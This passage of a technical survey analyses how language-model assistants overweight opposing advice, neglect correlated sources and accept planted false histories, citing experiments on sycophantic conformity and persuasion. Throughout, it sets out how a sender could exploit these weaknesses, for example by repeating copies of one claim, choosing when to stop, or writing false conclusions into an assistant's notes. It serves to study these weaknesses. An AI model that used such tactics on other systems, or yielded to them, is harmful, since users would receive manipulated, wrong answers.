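| 0 | – | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | Against A | 85% | 77% | 77% |
| 2 | For A | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| 3 | Against A | 85% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | Against A | 85% | 55% | 55% |
| 7 | Against A | 85% | 42% | 42% |
| 8 | For A | 90% | 67% | 55% |
| 9 | Against A | 85% | 42% | 31% |
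| 20 | For A | 90% | 67% | 6% |

Once the receiver favours B, evidence for A becomes the opposing evidence and gets the double weight. The eighth item therefore takes the receiver back to 67%, the ninth returns it to 42%, and its belief alternates between the two for as long as the stream continues. Balanced evidence cannot push the receiver any further, so the sender gains by choosing when to stop, ideally just after an opposing item.

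If the bias is anchored to the first answer, the sender no longer needs to choose when to stop. Each pair lowers the receiver's log-odds for A by 0.5, without limit, and after ten pairs the receiver gives A a 6% chance even though the evidence cancels out exactly. Such anchoring is conceivable because an assistant's first answer usually stays in its context. The two versions make clearly different predictions from the eighth item on.

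Neither version is divisible. If one opposing and one supporting item arrive together, their likelihood ratios cancel and the receiver stays at 90%, but if they arrive in turn, it ends at 85%. All seven items in a single message would have the same net effect as one opposing item and leave the receiver at 77% instead of 42%. For the version tied to the current answer, order also matters. Three supporting items followed by four opposing ones also lead to 42%, but the reverse order leads to 77%. The theorem in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* applies to the anchored version. It does not strictly apply to the other, which violates the continuity condition because the weights swap abruptly at even odds, but the arithmetic shows that timing changes the receiver's belief.

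The sender doesn't even have to select the items. Suppose that A is true and that the sender runs honest tests, each right 62% of the time, which makes every result worth 0.5. The average effect of a test on the asymmetric receiver is:

0.62 × 0.5 − 0.38 × 1.0 = −0.07

Honest evidence gradually erodes a true belief whenever the likelihood ratio of each result is below 2, the weight the receiver gives to opposing evidence. Stronger tests move the receiver toward the truth on average, so a sender who wants to undermine a true answer has a reason to prefer many weak tests to one strong one.

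Being free to choose when to stop testing helps a sender much more against an asymmetric receiver than against a correct updater. If A is true, a correct updater who starts at 90% has at most a one in nine chance of ever falling to 50%. (The odds against A start at 1/9 and, when A is true, keep the same expected value, so the chance that they ever reach 1 is at most one in nine.) The asymmetric receiver is certain to cross 50% eventually, after about forty tests on average, so a sender who can keep testing until then and stop always gets the receiver to switch.

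Some experiments suggest that language models do not have divisible rules. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), models received evidence from historical trials at London's Old Bailey over three rounds, with the most incriminating items either first or last. The order affected the models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to some extent. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a language model estimated an unknown function from observations that arrived one at a time. Its final estimate could change with the order of the observations, whereas the estimate from a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, never did.

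These results do not establish the asymmetric rule, and one finding points to a different order effect. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a context otherwise filled with neutral text. In four of the model configurations, including both modes of the open model Qwen3, the evidence moved the stated belief further when it came first. A change of favourite cannot explain this effect, because the context contained only one informative item. A sender would want to put its best evidence at the start of a document for such a model, but would want to put opposing evidence at the end of an exchange under the asymmetric rule.

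### Repetition and correlation neglect

Repetition works on a receiver with correlation neglect. Suppose a source is right 60% of the time, so that its report has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A receiver who starts at 50% should move to 60% after one report and stay there if it sees four copies. If it takes the five reports as independent, it multiplies the ratios:

1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 7.6

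and moves to 88%. It has given each report the right weight taken singly. The mistake lies in counting one source as five, so a better estimate of how reliable that source is would not correct it.

Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, prove that a sender with an unlimited number of signals can fully manipulate such a receiver. For each state of the world, the sender can choose any belief and bring the receiver arbitrarily close to it, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of signals grows.

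Sending copies of the same report is enough if the sender wants the receiver to hold the same belief whatever the true state is, as the prosecutor does. With more copies, each report can be weaker, and the prosecutor can issue it for more innocent defendants. The table compares this with the other biases in the prosecutor's original case, where the prior is 30%. The figures for base-rate neglect assume that every message except the last carries no information.

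| Messages | Correct updater | All evidence double-weighted (β = 2) | Base-rate neglect (α = 0.5) | Correlation neglect, identical reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 76% | 76% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 76% | 87% | 76% |
| 5 | 60% | 76% | 98% | 89% |
| 10 | 60% | 76% | Over 99% | 94% |

A receiver with correlation neglect handles a single message perfectly, so a test with single messages would not reveal the weakness. The uniform overreactor, by contrast, is vulnerable from the first message, and further messages do not make it more vulnerable.

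A sender who wants the receiver to be wrong whatever the truth is needs more than identical copies of one signal. In an example from Levy and colleagues, two states are equally likely, and the sender wants the receiver to assign the false one a probability of at least two-thirds. One signal achieves this a third of the time. Identical copies can achieve it at most half the time, because each report must favour the truth more often than not.

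The sender can get past that limit by planning when the signals disagree. It uses ten signals, each right 60% of the time. In one case out of three, all ten are right. In the other two, exactly four are right and six are wrong. Each signal is still right 60% of the time overall (1/3 × 100% + 2/3 × 40%), so checking any single source would reveal nothing wrong. But when six of the ten signals favour the false state, the receiver counts a net two signals for it and gives it a 69% chance. The sender succeeds two-thirds of the time, and more signals bring the rate closer to 100%. This works because the sender concentrates the correct signals in a few cases, which get more of them than the receiver needs, and leaves a narrow majority of wrong signals in each of the others.

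Levy and colleagues call this a worst case, in which the sender commits to a joint plan for all the signals, can use as many as it likes, and faces a receiver who suspects no connection between them. Someone who posts the same claim on several websites needs much less, because identical reports already work for a sender with a fixed goal. How far the claim moves an assistant depends on whether the assistant recognises that the reports share a source.

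### Learning an unknown bias by trial

In work by Pan and colleagues, a sender who does not know the receiver's bias starts with strong evidence and weakens it in small steps. To see why, suppose the receiver's belief starts at 25%, it acts once that belief reaches 60%, and it updates only 70% as far as it should. The sender sees only whether the receiver acts. To get the receiver to act, the sender needs evidence that warrants a belief of 75%, which it can produce a third of the time.

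A cautious sender who guesses 60% instead of 70% uses stronger evidence than necessary, enough to warrant 83%. The receiver still acts, and the success rate falls only from 33% to 30%. A bold sender who guesses 80% uses evidence that warrants 69%, which takes the receiver only to 56%, so it never acts. Similarly, a seller who prices an item slightly too high loses the whole sale, not just the small difference lost by pricing it slightly too low.

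Pan and colleagues propose a search that takes equal steps from the cautious side. When a step goes too far, the sender returns to the last guess that worked and squares the step size, from 1/2 to 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/256. Each phase includes at most one failure. Later phases have more cautious trials, but the loss from each is correspondingly smaller, so the expected loss per phase stays bounded. Six phases are enough to find the fraction to within a millionth. Binary search, which tries the middle of the remaining range each time, takes about twenty informative trials over a million rounds, and many of them may be too bold. Its total loss over T rounds grows in proportion to log T, while the loss from Pan and colleagues' method grows in proportion to log log T. A matching lower bound proves that no method can improve on log log T growth.

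The result extends to any finite number of states and actions. If the sender must learn the prior as well as the bias, the same rate is possible with two states and two actions, but in general the loss grows at least as fast as log T.

This model covers only underweighting, not asymmetric updating. An asymmetric receiver would be harder to handle, because the sender would have to learn two weights and find out whether the asymmetry follows the current answer or stays with the first. The method also relies on a clean response to every trial. An assistant may answer the same message differently on different runs, so a single refusal would not prove that the evidence was too weak. Pan and colleagues leave open how noisy responses would change the guarantees.

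## Experiments with opposing and supporting advice

The most direct evidence that some models update asymmetrically comes from the latitude experiments that Kumaran and colleagues published in July 2025.

### The latitude task

Each trial has two turns. In the first, the model answers a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The researchers made the wrong option by adding or subtracting half the true latitude, aiming for about 75% accuracy. In the second turn, the model receives advice and gives a final answer.

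The second prompt varied in three ways. It either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". The invented adviser, described as another language model trained on the same data, agreed with the first answer, chose the other option, or had its answer replaced with "xx". The prompt also gave the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, with a note that 50% is random chance. The main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations.

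A language model has no access to an answer that is missing from its context, so the researchers could record its confidence in the first turn and then advise it as if it had never answered. Experiments on people can't do this because people remember their first answers.

The researchers read the model's confidence from its token probabilities. Since these were too extreme, they divided the underlying scores by 3.3, the value that best matched confidence to accuracy on 40,000 separate questions. They then calculated how confident an ideal observer would be after the advice, given the model's first confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. All the comparisons use confidence in the model's first answer, even when its final answer is different.

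The researchers also tested Gemma 3 27B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and a small DeepSeek chat model. All five models date from early 2025 or earlier and belong to an older generation than the assistants of late 2026.

### Too much weight on opposing advice

When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma 3 12B's confidence 2.58 times as far as a Bayesian update would have. Supporting advice moved it 1.095 times as far, which is close to correct. The model changed its answer in 85.0% of trials with opposing advice and almost never after supporting advice. It changed its answer in 32.5% of all trials with the first answer hidden, so it must have done so in about 12% of those where the advice was blank.

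In the earlier example, the model is 80% sure and the adviser has a 70% record. Opposing advice should lower the model's confidence by 16.8 points, to 63%. A fall 2.58 times as large leaves it at about 37%, so the model switches its answer. Supporting advice should raise confidence to 90%, and a rise 1.095 times as large would take it to 91%.

Kumaran and colleagues also calculated an over/underconfidence score, the average gap between the model's final confidence and the ideal observer's. With the first answer hidden, the score was −0.300 after opposing advice, meaning that the model's final confidence was on average 30 percentage points too low. The score was +0.051 after supporting advice and 0.001 after blank advice. Because the blank-advice score was close to zero, asking this model the same question twice did not in itself appear to shift its average confidence.

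### When the model can see its first answer

When the prompt showed Gemma 3 12B its first answer, the model changed it in only 39.2% of trials with opposing advice, and never after blank or supporting advice. Seeing the answer also made the model more confident. After blank advice, which contained no new information, its confidence ended 21 points too high. Kumaran and colleagues call this extra confidence a choice-supportive bias.

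The two biases pull in opposite directions, and with the first answer in view they roughly cancelled, leaving the model's confidence near the right level after opposing advice. The score was +0.086, much closer to zero than the −0.300 with the answer hidden. But once the researchers subtracted the average boost from seeing the answer, opposing advice had still moved the model's confidence 2.0 times as far as it should have.

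| Model | Opposing advice, ratio to Bayes | Supporting advice, ratio to Bayes | Changed when opposed, answer hidden | Changed when opposed, answer shown | Score when opposed, hidden | Score when opposed, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.58 | 1.095 | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.300 | +0.086 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.40 | 1.26 | 73.8% | 39.2% | −0.338 | +0.007 |
| GPT-4o | 2.44 | 1.08 | 87.9% | 83.8% | −0.312 | −0.250 |
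| o1-preview | – | – | 81.8% | 36.2% | – | – |

GPT-4o's biases did not cancel each other out. It changed most of its answers after opposing advice, even when it could see those answers. The table has no confidence figures for o1-preview because the researchers lacked its token probabilities. The DeepSeek model changed its answer more often after supporting advice (47.2%) than after opposing advice (33.7%), so it was not following the advice sensibly.

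Most of these models are therefore easiest for a sender to sway when they can't see their earlier answer. This can happen in a fresh session, after a summary of a long conversation leaves the answer out, or when one agent hands a task to another without its conclusions. Kumaran and colleagues did not test these situations, but in each of them a model would receive opposing advice under conditions much like those of the hidden trials.

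The protection might have come from simple copying, so the researchers also tried a task in which the model only had to pick the even number out of two. The model changed the visible answer 8.8% of the time when it was the model's own and 74.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced it with a wrong one, so it was clearly checking the answer against the question.

Whose answer was shown also seemed to matter. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model of similar size, showing it no longer made the model less likely to change its answer. The model changed its answer in 33.2% of trials when the earlier answer was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) supports this result. It found that, across six open models, models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers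 from a user.

A newer experiment found little sign that ownership matters. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B exam questions that it answered correctly only some of the time, followed by a note endorsing a wrong option. Showing the model its own correct answer and reasoning before the note reduced the note's effect by 22.3 percentage points. Presenting the same text as another participant's solution reduced it by 22.2 points. This result may be compatible with Kumaran and colleagues' finding, because they showed only an answer letter, whereas worked reasoning is evidence whoever wrote it. Ni also tested a quoted answer without reasoning, which would have been a closer comparison, but too many outputs were cut off to draw a conclusion.

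The bias that protects correct answers also protects wrong ones. When Qwen3.5-27B had first answered incorrectly, a short note naming the right option corrected 80.2% of its answers if the context contained no earlier answer, but only 23.3% if it contained the model's own answer and reasoning. A sender who can get a false answer into the conversation early might therefore benefit from this bias instead of being hindered by it.

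### Advice from a coin flip

Kumaran and colleagues measured how confident the model must be to resist opposing advice, using 10,000 questions per condition with the first answer hidden. The model nearly always switched below a certain level of confidence and mostly kept its answer above it. The table gives the confidence at which it switched half the time. With two options, a model that updates correctly should switch only if the adviser is more likely to be right, so its threshold should equal the adviser's accuracy.

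| Adviser's stated accuracy | Correct threshold | Gemma 3 12B's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser who is right 50% of the time on a two-option question is no better than a coin flip, and the prompt stated this. The adviser's opinion should not have changed the model's answers, but it flipped half of those the model held with about 77% confidence. A sender can sometimes change answers like these just by naming the other option, without good evidence or a source with a good record.

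A heavier weight on the evidence cannot produce this result by itself, because advice no more accurate than a coin flip has a log likelihood ratio of zero, and zero times any weight is still zero. On the log-odds scale, the three correct thresholds are 0, 0.41 and 0.85, and the observed ones are 1.21, 2.44 and 3.18. The observed thresholds roughly fit a fixed shift of about 1.2 whenever the adviser disagrees, plus two to three times the proper weight on the adviser's accuracy.

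Over a long conversation, a sender could repeatedly lower the confidence of a receiver with a fixed push just by disagreeing, even if the sender's opinion is worthless. Repeating a worthless opinion would not move a receiver that only overweights evidence. The latitude task did not test whether the push repeats, because each trial contained only one piece of advice.

### How well the ratio measures the bias

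Kumaran and colleagues calculated a ratio for each trial by dividing the observed change in confidence by the correct change. When the correct change is close to zero, even a small observed change produces a very large ratio. When the adviser is right only half the time, the correct change is exactly zero and the ratio is undefined. They report ratios "across all accuracies" but don't explain how they treated those trials.

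Strong advice, by contrast, leaves little room for overreaction because confidence cannot fall below zero. A model that is 80% sure should fall to 31% when a 90% accurate adviser disagrees, and even a fall to zero would be only 1.6 times as large. If the adviser is always right, overreaction is impossible. The average of 2.58 must therefore combine larger ratios for weak advice with smaller ones for strong advice, so a sender could not rely on it for any particular message.

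The over/underconfidence scores use differences, so they avoid the division. They also show an asymmetry in Gemma 3 12B, whose error is about six times as large after opposing advice as after supporting advice.

Some of the asymmetry comes from the probability scale, because a model that is 80% sure can lose 80 points but gain only 20. If the model in the example gave all evidence twice its proper weight in log-odds, its confidence would fall 2.2 times as far as it should after opposing advice but rise only 1.5 times as far after supporting advice, even though the bias is symmetrical. In the same example, the measured ratios of 2.58 for opposing advice and 1.095 for supporting advice correspond to log-odds weights of about 2.3 and 1.1, so the asymmetry is a little smaller in log-odds but still substantial.

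The result for GPT-4o is less secure. With its first answer hidden, its confidence in that answer fell by 15 points even when the advice was blank. This drift makes its reaction to opposition look larger and its reaction to support look smaller. A rough correction is to subtract the drift from both scores:

| Model | Drift after blank advice | Overshoot after opposing advice, corrected | Overshoot after supporting advice, corrected |
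|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.08 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The asymmetry remains clear in the two Gemma models but almost disappears in GPT-4o, which seems to overreact to advice in both directions. The correction is accurate only if the drift is the same whatever the advice, which may not be true near the top of the scale.

The adviser was invented, but this does not affect the comparison with Bayes' rule, which needs only the adviser's stated accuracy. However, the prompt also said that the adviser had been trained on exactly the same data as the model it advised, and two models with the same training may make the same mistakes. The ideal-observer calculation did not account for this possibility.

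If the adviser tends to make the same mistakes as the models, the models would be overweighting both opposing and supporting advice. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and the adviser is right 80% of the time when the model is right but 30% of the time when it is wrong. The adviser is still right 70% of the time overall, but its opposition should now lower the model's confidence from 80% to only 73%, and its agreement should raise it to only 82%. A model that falls to 37% after opposition has then overreacted even more than the ratio of 2.58 implies, and a model that rises to 91% after agreement has overreacted too.

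The advice also always came just before the final answer, where it may have the most effect. Ni tested Qwen3.5-27B on questions it otherwise almost never missed. A short note naming a wrong option caused errors 21.7% of the time when it came immediately before the answer and 10.9% when it came in the opening instructions. A web page the assistant read much earlier might therefore have less influence than the latitude task suggests.

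The bias extends beyond two-option questions about latitude. Kumaran and colleagues also gave Gemma 3 12B factual questions with four options and fitted a regression to its final confidence and changes of mind. The version with separate weights for opposing and supporting advice predicted its behaviour best, although that version was also more flexible in other ways. Without refitting, the same regression closely predicted Gemma's answers to a set of school maths problems.

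### Deference as a rival explanation

The models may have been deferring to the adviser instead of misjudging the evidence. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may encourage deference, but they doubt that this is the whole explanation. They argue that sycophantic models are usually thought to overweight both agreement and disagreement, while their models overweighted only disagreement. But deference might barely show when the adviser agrees with the model, because the model already holds the adviser's view and has little room to move toward it.

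A stronger test removes the adviser altogether. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) ran this test on six older open models with seven sets of questions. After a model had answered correctly, they inserted six unattributed lines asserting a wrong option. The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when only asked to double-check. Attributing the lines to numbered people lowered the rate to 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%.

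Most of the effect therefore does not depend on a named person or group, although a model might still take the unattributed lines as the user's own opinion. When the lines named an option that did not exist, the rate fell to 15.2%, so the models did not simply follow any answer-like text. They were also rather unstable, abandoning 25.7% of their correct answers even when all six lines asserted the correct option.

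An experiment on model weights also suggests that deference and ordinary updating overlap. Shapira and colleagues identified 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy in each of two older open models and set them to zero. The models then gave in to users less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools. Their scores on general tasks barely changed, so broad damage is unlikely to be the cause.

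Deference might still explain why a model's stated answer changes more than the information behind it. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer. When a model gave in, Ni and Zou searched its internal activity for the middle step of its original answer, in this case Spain. They found clear traces of it in three of the four models tested when the models' earlier answers were visible.

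In the two Qwen models, artificially strengthening the trace brought back the original answer up to 41% and 19% of the time, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated country, city or university. Some of the models' concessions may therefore have been closer to compliance than to a change of belief, though Ni and Zou caution that a model can represent a fact without believing it. A sender who only wants the assistant to state the wrong answer succeeds whether or not its belief changes.

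### Evidence from newer models

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version of the Kumaran study in 2026. No one appears to have published a repeat of the full latitude experiment on models released in 2026. Ni and Zou came closest to repeating the comparison between hidden and visible answers. They measured how often a model gave in to the three wrong peers on questions it had first answered correctly.

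| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Gave in, earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% |

The three newer models all gave in more often when they could not see their earlier answer, by 11 to 81 points. Llama-3.1-8B, an older model that received its prompts in a different format, gave in less often. Ni and Zou had not planned this comparison and treat it as exploratory. They also gave no accuracy figures for the peers and did not measure the models' confidence, so their results cannot show whether giving in was an overreaction.

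The more recent commercial models that Shapira and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, responded to a source's stated accuracy as the models in the latitude task did. But the stated accuracies were 20%, 50% and 90%, and the questions had up to ten options, so even a source that is right 20% of the time can beat chance. The experiment therefore does not repeat the test with an adviser whose answers are no better than chance.

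Shapira and colleagues did not compare the models' confidence with an ideal observer's either, so no one has yet measured how much today's leading assistants overweight opposing advice. Some experiments with other kinds of evidence find the reverse bias.

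## Experiments with other kinds of evidence

In the latitude task, an adviser named an option without giving a reason. A sender can also supply facts, such as measurements, test results or exceptions to a rule. Experiments with facts do not fully reproduce the latitude result, in which models overreacted to opposing advice but responded about correctly to supporting advice. In some of these experiments, models overreacted to new evidence in general, and in one, many models hardly revised an answer they had already given.

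### Bad news and good news about patients

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, used real hospital records to have models estimate the risk that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. At 4,545 points in those records, they kept the patient's history and the model's previous estimate fixed and replaced the new respiratory readings with invented ones that showed the patient getting worse or better by the same number of units. In the strongest version, the breathing rate changed by 14 breaths a minute and oxygen saturation by 7 percentage points. They ran this test only on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its reasoning switched off.

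| Strength of evidence | Change in estimated risk, worsening | Change in estimated risk, improving | Difference in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 points | −11.7 points | 4.8 points |
| Moderate | +30.9 points | −18.7 points | 12.1 points |
| Strong | +45.2 points | −25.6 points | 19.7 points |

The model changed its risk estimate more after bad news, but bad news does not always contradict the estimate. Signs of deterioration count against an estimate of 20% but support an estimate of 80%.

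A correct updater could produce the differences in the table, so they do not establish a bias of either kind. Suppose its estimate starts at 31% and it sees evidence of worsening with a likelihood ratio of 7. The estimate rises 45 points, to 76%. Equally strong evidence of improvement would instead lower it 25 points, to 6%. These changes almost exactly match the model's average changes after strong evidence.

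Zeng and Zhang therefore also divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction. On this measure, the model responded slightly more to improvement when the evidence was subtle (by 0.03), and more to worsening when it was moderate (by 0.06) or strong (by 0.16). This is better evidence of an asymmetry, since the correct updater in the example would move 65% of the way up and 81% of the way down, for a score of −0.16.

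Most of the effect came from patients whose risk the model had rated lowest. With strong evidence, their score was 0.32, while the other three risk groups scored between 0.04 and 0.07. For low-risk patients, bad news was also opposing evidence, so the model may have given extra weight to either bad news or opposing evidence. The invented readings could also explain the result, because Zeng and Zhang kept them within physiological limits. An oxygen saturation of 97% can fall by seven points but rise by only three, so the "matched" good news was probably weaker for patients who were already nearly normal.

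Two control conditions are more informative for a sender. When the prompt stated that no new measurements were available, the model's estimate did not change. When the prompt repeated the previous readings, the estimate stayed the same 97% of the time. A receiver with base-rate neglect would have changed its estimate even without new measurements, and one with correlation neglect would have counted the repeated readings twice. This model did neither, at least when the prompt made the repetition obvious.

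### After the model has given an answer

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of the opposite bias. It tested nine models on rules with exceptions, like the rule that birds fly and the exception that penguins do not. The test used invented words so that models could not answer from memory. Each model answered a question with "yes", "no" or "unknown", then received facts one at a time and answered again after each. A formal procedure determined the correct answer at every step.

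Sadhu and colleagues compared the models' accuracy on turns that followed a "yes", when a new fact either supported or defeated that answer. Accuracy was significantly higher after supporting facts in 17 of 19 comparisons. On one of the two kinds of task, which used chains of general rules, GPT-5.1 gave the right answer after only 3.5% of the defeating facts, 94 percentage points below its accuracy after supporting facts. The gap was 9 points for Gemma-4-31B. For Qwen3-32B, it was 67 points with reasoning switched off and 1 point with it on. Reasoning did not reliably remove the gap, however. GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, and its gap was 67 points.

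Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but a model that repeated its last answer every time would produce the largest possible gap, because it would be right after every supporting fact and wrong after every defeating one. The gap therefore measures reluctance to change an answer and does not show that a model gives supporting evidence too much weight. It also can't reveal overreaction, because the correct response to a defeating fact is a complete reversal, and no model can go further than that. In the latitude task, by contrast, an adviser with a 70% record left plenty of room to overreact.

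An earlier estimate can also pull a model's later ones towards it. In a second experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the current patient data the same and changed only the number that the prompt gave as the model's previous estimate. Raising that number from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points. When the model had to predict whether patients would need drugs to support their blood pressure, the effect was 24 points. The previous estimate came with no findings or reasons, so it gave the model little reason to shift that much.

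A sender who can write to the assistant's notes could exploit this by misreporting what the assistant had concluded. Wang and Koch (2026) tested this kind of false history in *Beyond Sycophancy*. They asked eight models to judge moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7, then showed each model a position it had not chosen, presented as an earlier answer from the model itself, the user or another AI. The table shows how often four of the models then preferred the planted position to their real one.

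| Model | Attributed to the model itself | Attributed to the user | Attributed to another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |

The three newer models resisted false histories much better than GPT-4o. But when a false history worked, it was hard to undo. After each success, Wang and Koch gave the model an argument for its real position. In seven of the eight models, 26% to 47% of the planted answers survived, and in the eighth, Qwen-2.5, 86% did. The failure is mainly misplaced trust, since the model accepts a false record of what it thought.

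### Arguments for distant positions

Wang and Koch also tested how far an argument could move the models. They reminded each model of its real answer to a dilemma and argued for a different position on the scale. When the argument favoured a position two steps away, Claude Sonnet 4.5's probability for that position rose by 39 points on average, and its probability for its original answer fell by 54. When the position was five steps away, its probability did not rise, but the probability of the original answer still fell by 26 points.

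In all eight models, the original answer lost more probability than the advocated one gained, which Wang and Koch call asymmetric updating. This differs from the asymmetry in the latitude task, which compares opposing evidence with supporting evidence. A correct updater could also show the pattern Wang and Koch found. For example, someone half persuaded by an argument for position 7 might move from 2 to 4, so 2 loses probability and 7 gains none. Since the dilemmas have no right answer, the experiment also can't show whether the models moved too far.

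Most of the models moved a larger share of the way towards the sender's position when it was closer to their own. When the two positions were within two steps of each other, seven of the eight models closed between 31% and 50% of the gap. At four steps or more, the same seven closed between 7% and 38%. The exception was DeepSeek-V3.2, which moved more readily towards distant positions. The pattern may be specific to moral questions, since three of the four models tested on 17 factual questions showed no significant effect of distance.

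### Who presents the evidence

Jhang measured how much less the same information influences models when it is presented as hearsay. The models read an image caption and estimated the probability of a statement about the scene. They then saw a sentence that a person had written to make the statement more or less likely. One version introduced the sentence with "Here is something else you learned", and the other with "Someone said that".

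In 15 model configurations, the plainly stated sentences moved estimates in the intended direction by 16 to 29 points on average. Hearsay wording reduced this movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of them. Some reduction is correct because an unnamed speaker may be wrong, but the materials don't establish how much. Hearsay also made models less predictable, increasing the share of estimates that moved the wrong way in the seven configurations for which Jhang reports that share. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it rose from 9% to 12%.

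The same data give a rough comparison of evidence for and against a claim, with no common direction:

| Model | Strengthening sentence, stated | Weakening sentence, stated | Strengthening sentence, hearsay | Weakening sentence, hearsay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | +14.4 | −25.6 | +4.7 | −25.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | +15.9 | −21.3 | +15.0 | −18.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +25.9 | −24.7 | +23.3 | −16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +25.4 | −18.6 | +24.0 | −13.9 |

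The two small open models moved further after weakening sentences, Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved further after strengthening ones, and GPT-6.1 Sol moved about equally. These differences don't establish a bias, because the sentences were not matched for strength and a weakening sentence opposes a model's view only if the model already thought the statement likely. They do make it doubtful that a sender could apply the latitude result to an unfamiliar model. The effect of hearsay is no easier to predict, since it removed most of the effect of strengthening sentences on OLMo-2 but mainly reduced the effect of weakening ones on GPT-6.1 Sol.

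The number of sources that disagree with a model also matters, though the effect is not always proportional. Wang and Koch had a model discuss a moral dilemma with three copies of itself, each assigned a position. The two weakest models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, lost confidence steadily as more copies disagreed. Five more capable models stayed at least as confident as before when two copies disagreed and one agreed. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-3.7-Max even became more confident than when all three agreed. When all three copies disagreed, GPT-5.4's confidence in its first answer fell by 38 points, while GPT-5.4-mini's still rose. For some models, then, a single source that agrees with the model can undo most of what a sender gains from having several sources disagree with it.

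### How strong the evidence is

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* tests models on claims in biology, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. The model sees up to 16 results of varying quality from related experiments and gives a probability after each. The paper scores these probabilities against the result of a real experiment that the model does not see, which settles whether the claim is true.

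The benchmark compares how far a model's log-odds moved with how much the odds of the claim really changed in cases where the model made updates of that size. A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means they are too large. All the models had slopes below 1. Qwen3-30B without reasoning had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had slopes between that and 0.89, the slope of a version of Qwen3 trained on this task. The slope pools evidence for and against the claim, so it measures overall overreaction but doesn't measure asymmetry. Some of the apparent overreaction may be noise, because random variation in a model's stated probabilities would lower the slope even if its average response were correct.

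The benchmark also tests whether one result for a claim and one against it together move a model by the sum of their separate effects, as they should. In Qwen3-30B without reasoning, the discrepancy was equivalent to multiplying or dividing the odds by almost six. This model's updates therefore depend on whether conflicting results arrive together or separately, and a sender needs that dependence to gain from timing.

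Bets in poker are another kind of evidence, because a player can use them to infer an opponent's cards. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 probability estimates from Llama-3.1-70B in two-player games and compared them with a Bayesian calculation. The model's updates were three to six times too large and almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence, with a correlation of about 0.06. The model gave the worst class of hands a probability of 17%, compared with 66% in the calculation.

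Ilanyan and Jain describe these updates as close to a fixed size. A receiver that updates this way overreacts to weak evidence and underreacts to conclusive evidence, which could reconcile some of the conflicting results. The advice in the latitude task was often weak, and the models overreacted to it, even when the adviser was no better than a coin flip. The defeating facts in DERELAB were conclusive, and most models underreacted to them.

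The strength of the evidence can't explain everything, though. In the clinical experiment, Qwen3-8B's changes grew with each step up in strength in more than 97% of cases, and the main model in the latitude task was too sensitive to the adviser's accuracy. A proper test would follow one model from very weak to conclusive evidence, with a correct answer for each step, and none of these experiments does that.

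Cheng and colleagues calculated approximate Bayesian posteriors for those trials in their Old Bailey persuasion games where the pieces of evidence were roughly independent. The beliefs of large models correlated moderately with these posteriors. The correlation shows that the models could tell stronger cases from weaker ones, but not whether they updated their beliefs by the right amount. A model's estimates could all be twice as far from their average as they should be and still correlate perfectly with the posteriors.

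### How much evidence the model already has

How far new evidence should move an estimate also depends on how much evidence the receiver has already seen. Li and colleagues followed their record or summary of 64 coin tosses with 16 new ones, so the new tosses should have had about a fifth of the weight in the updated estimate (16 out of 80).

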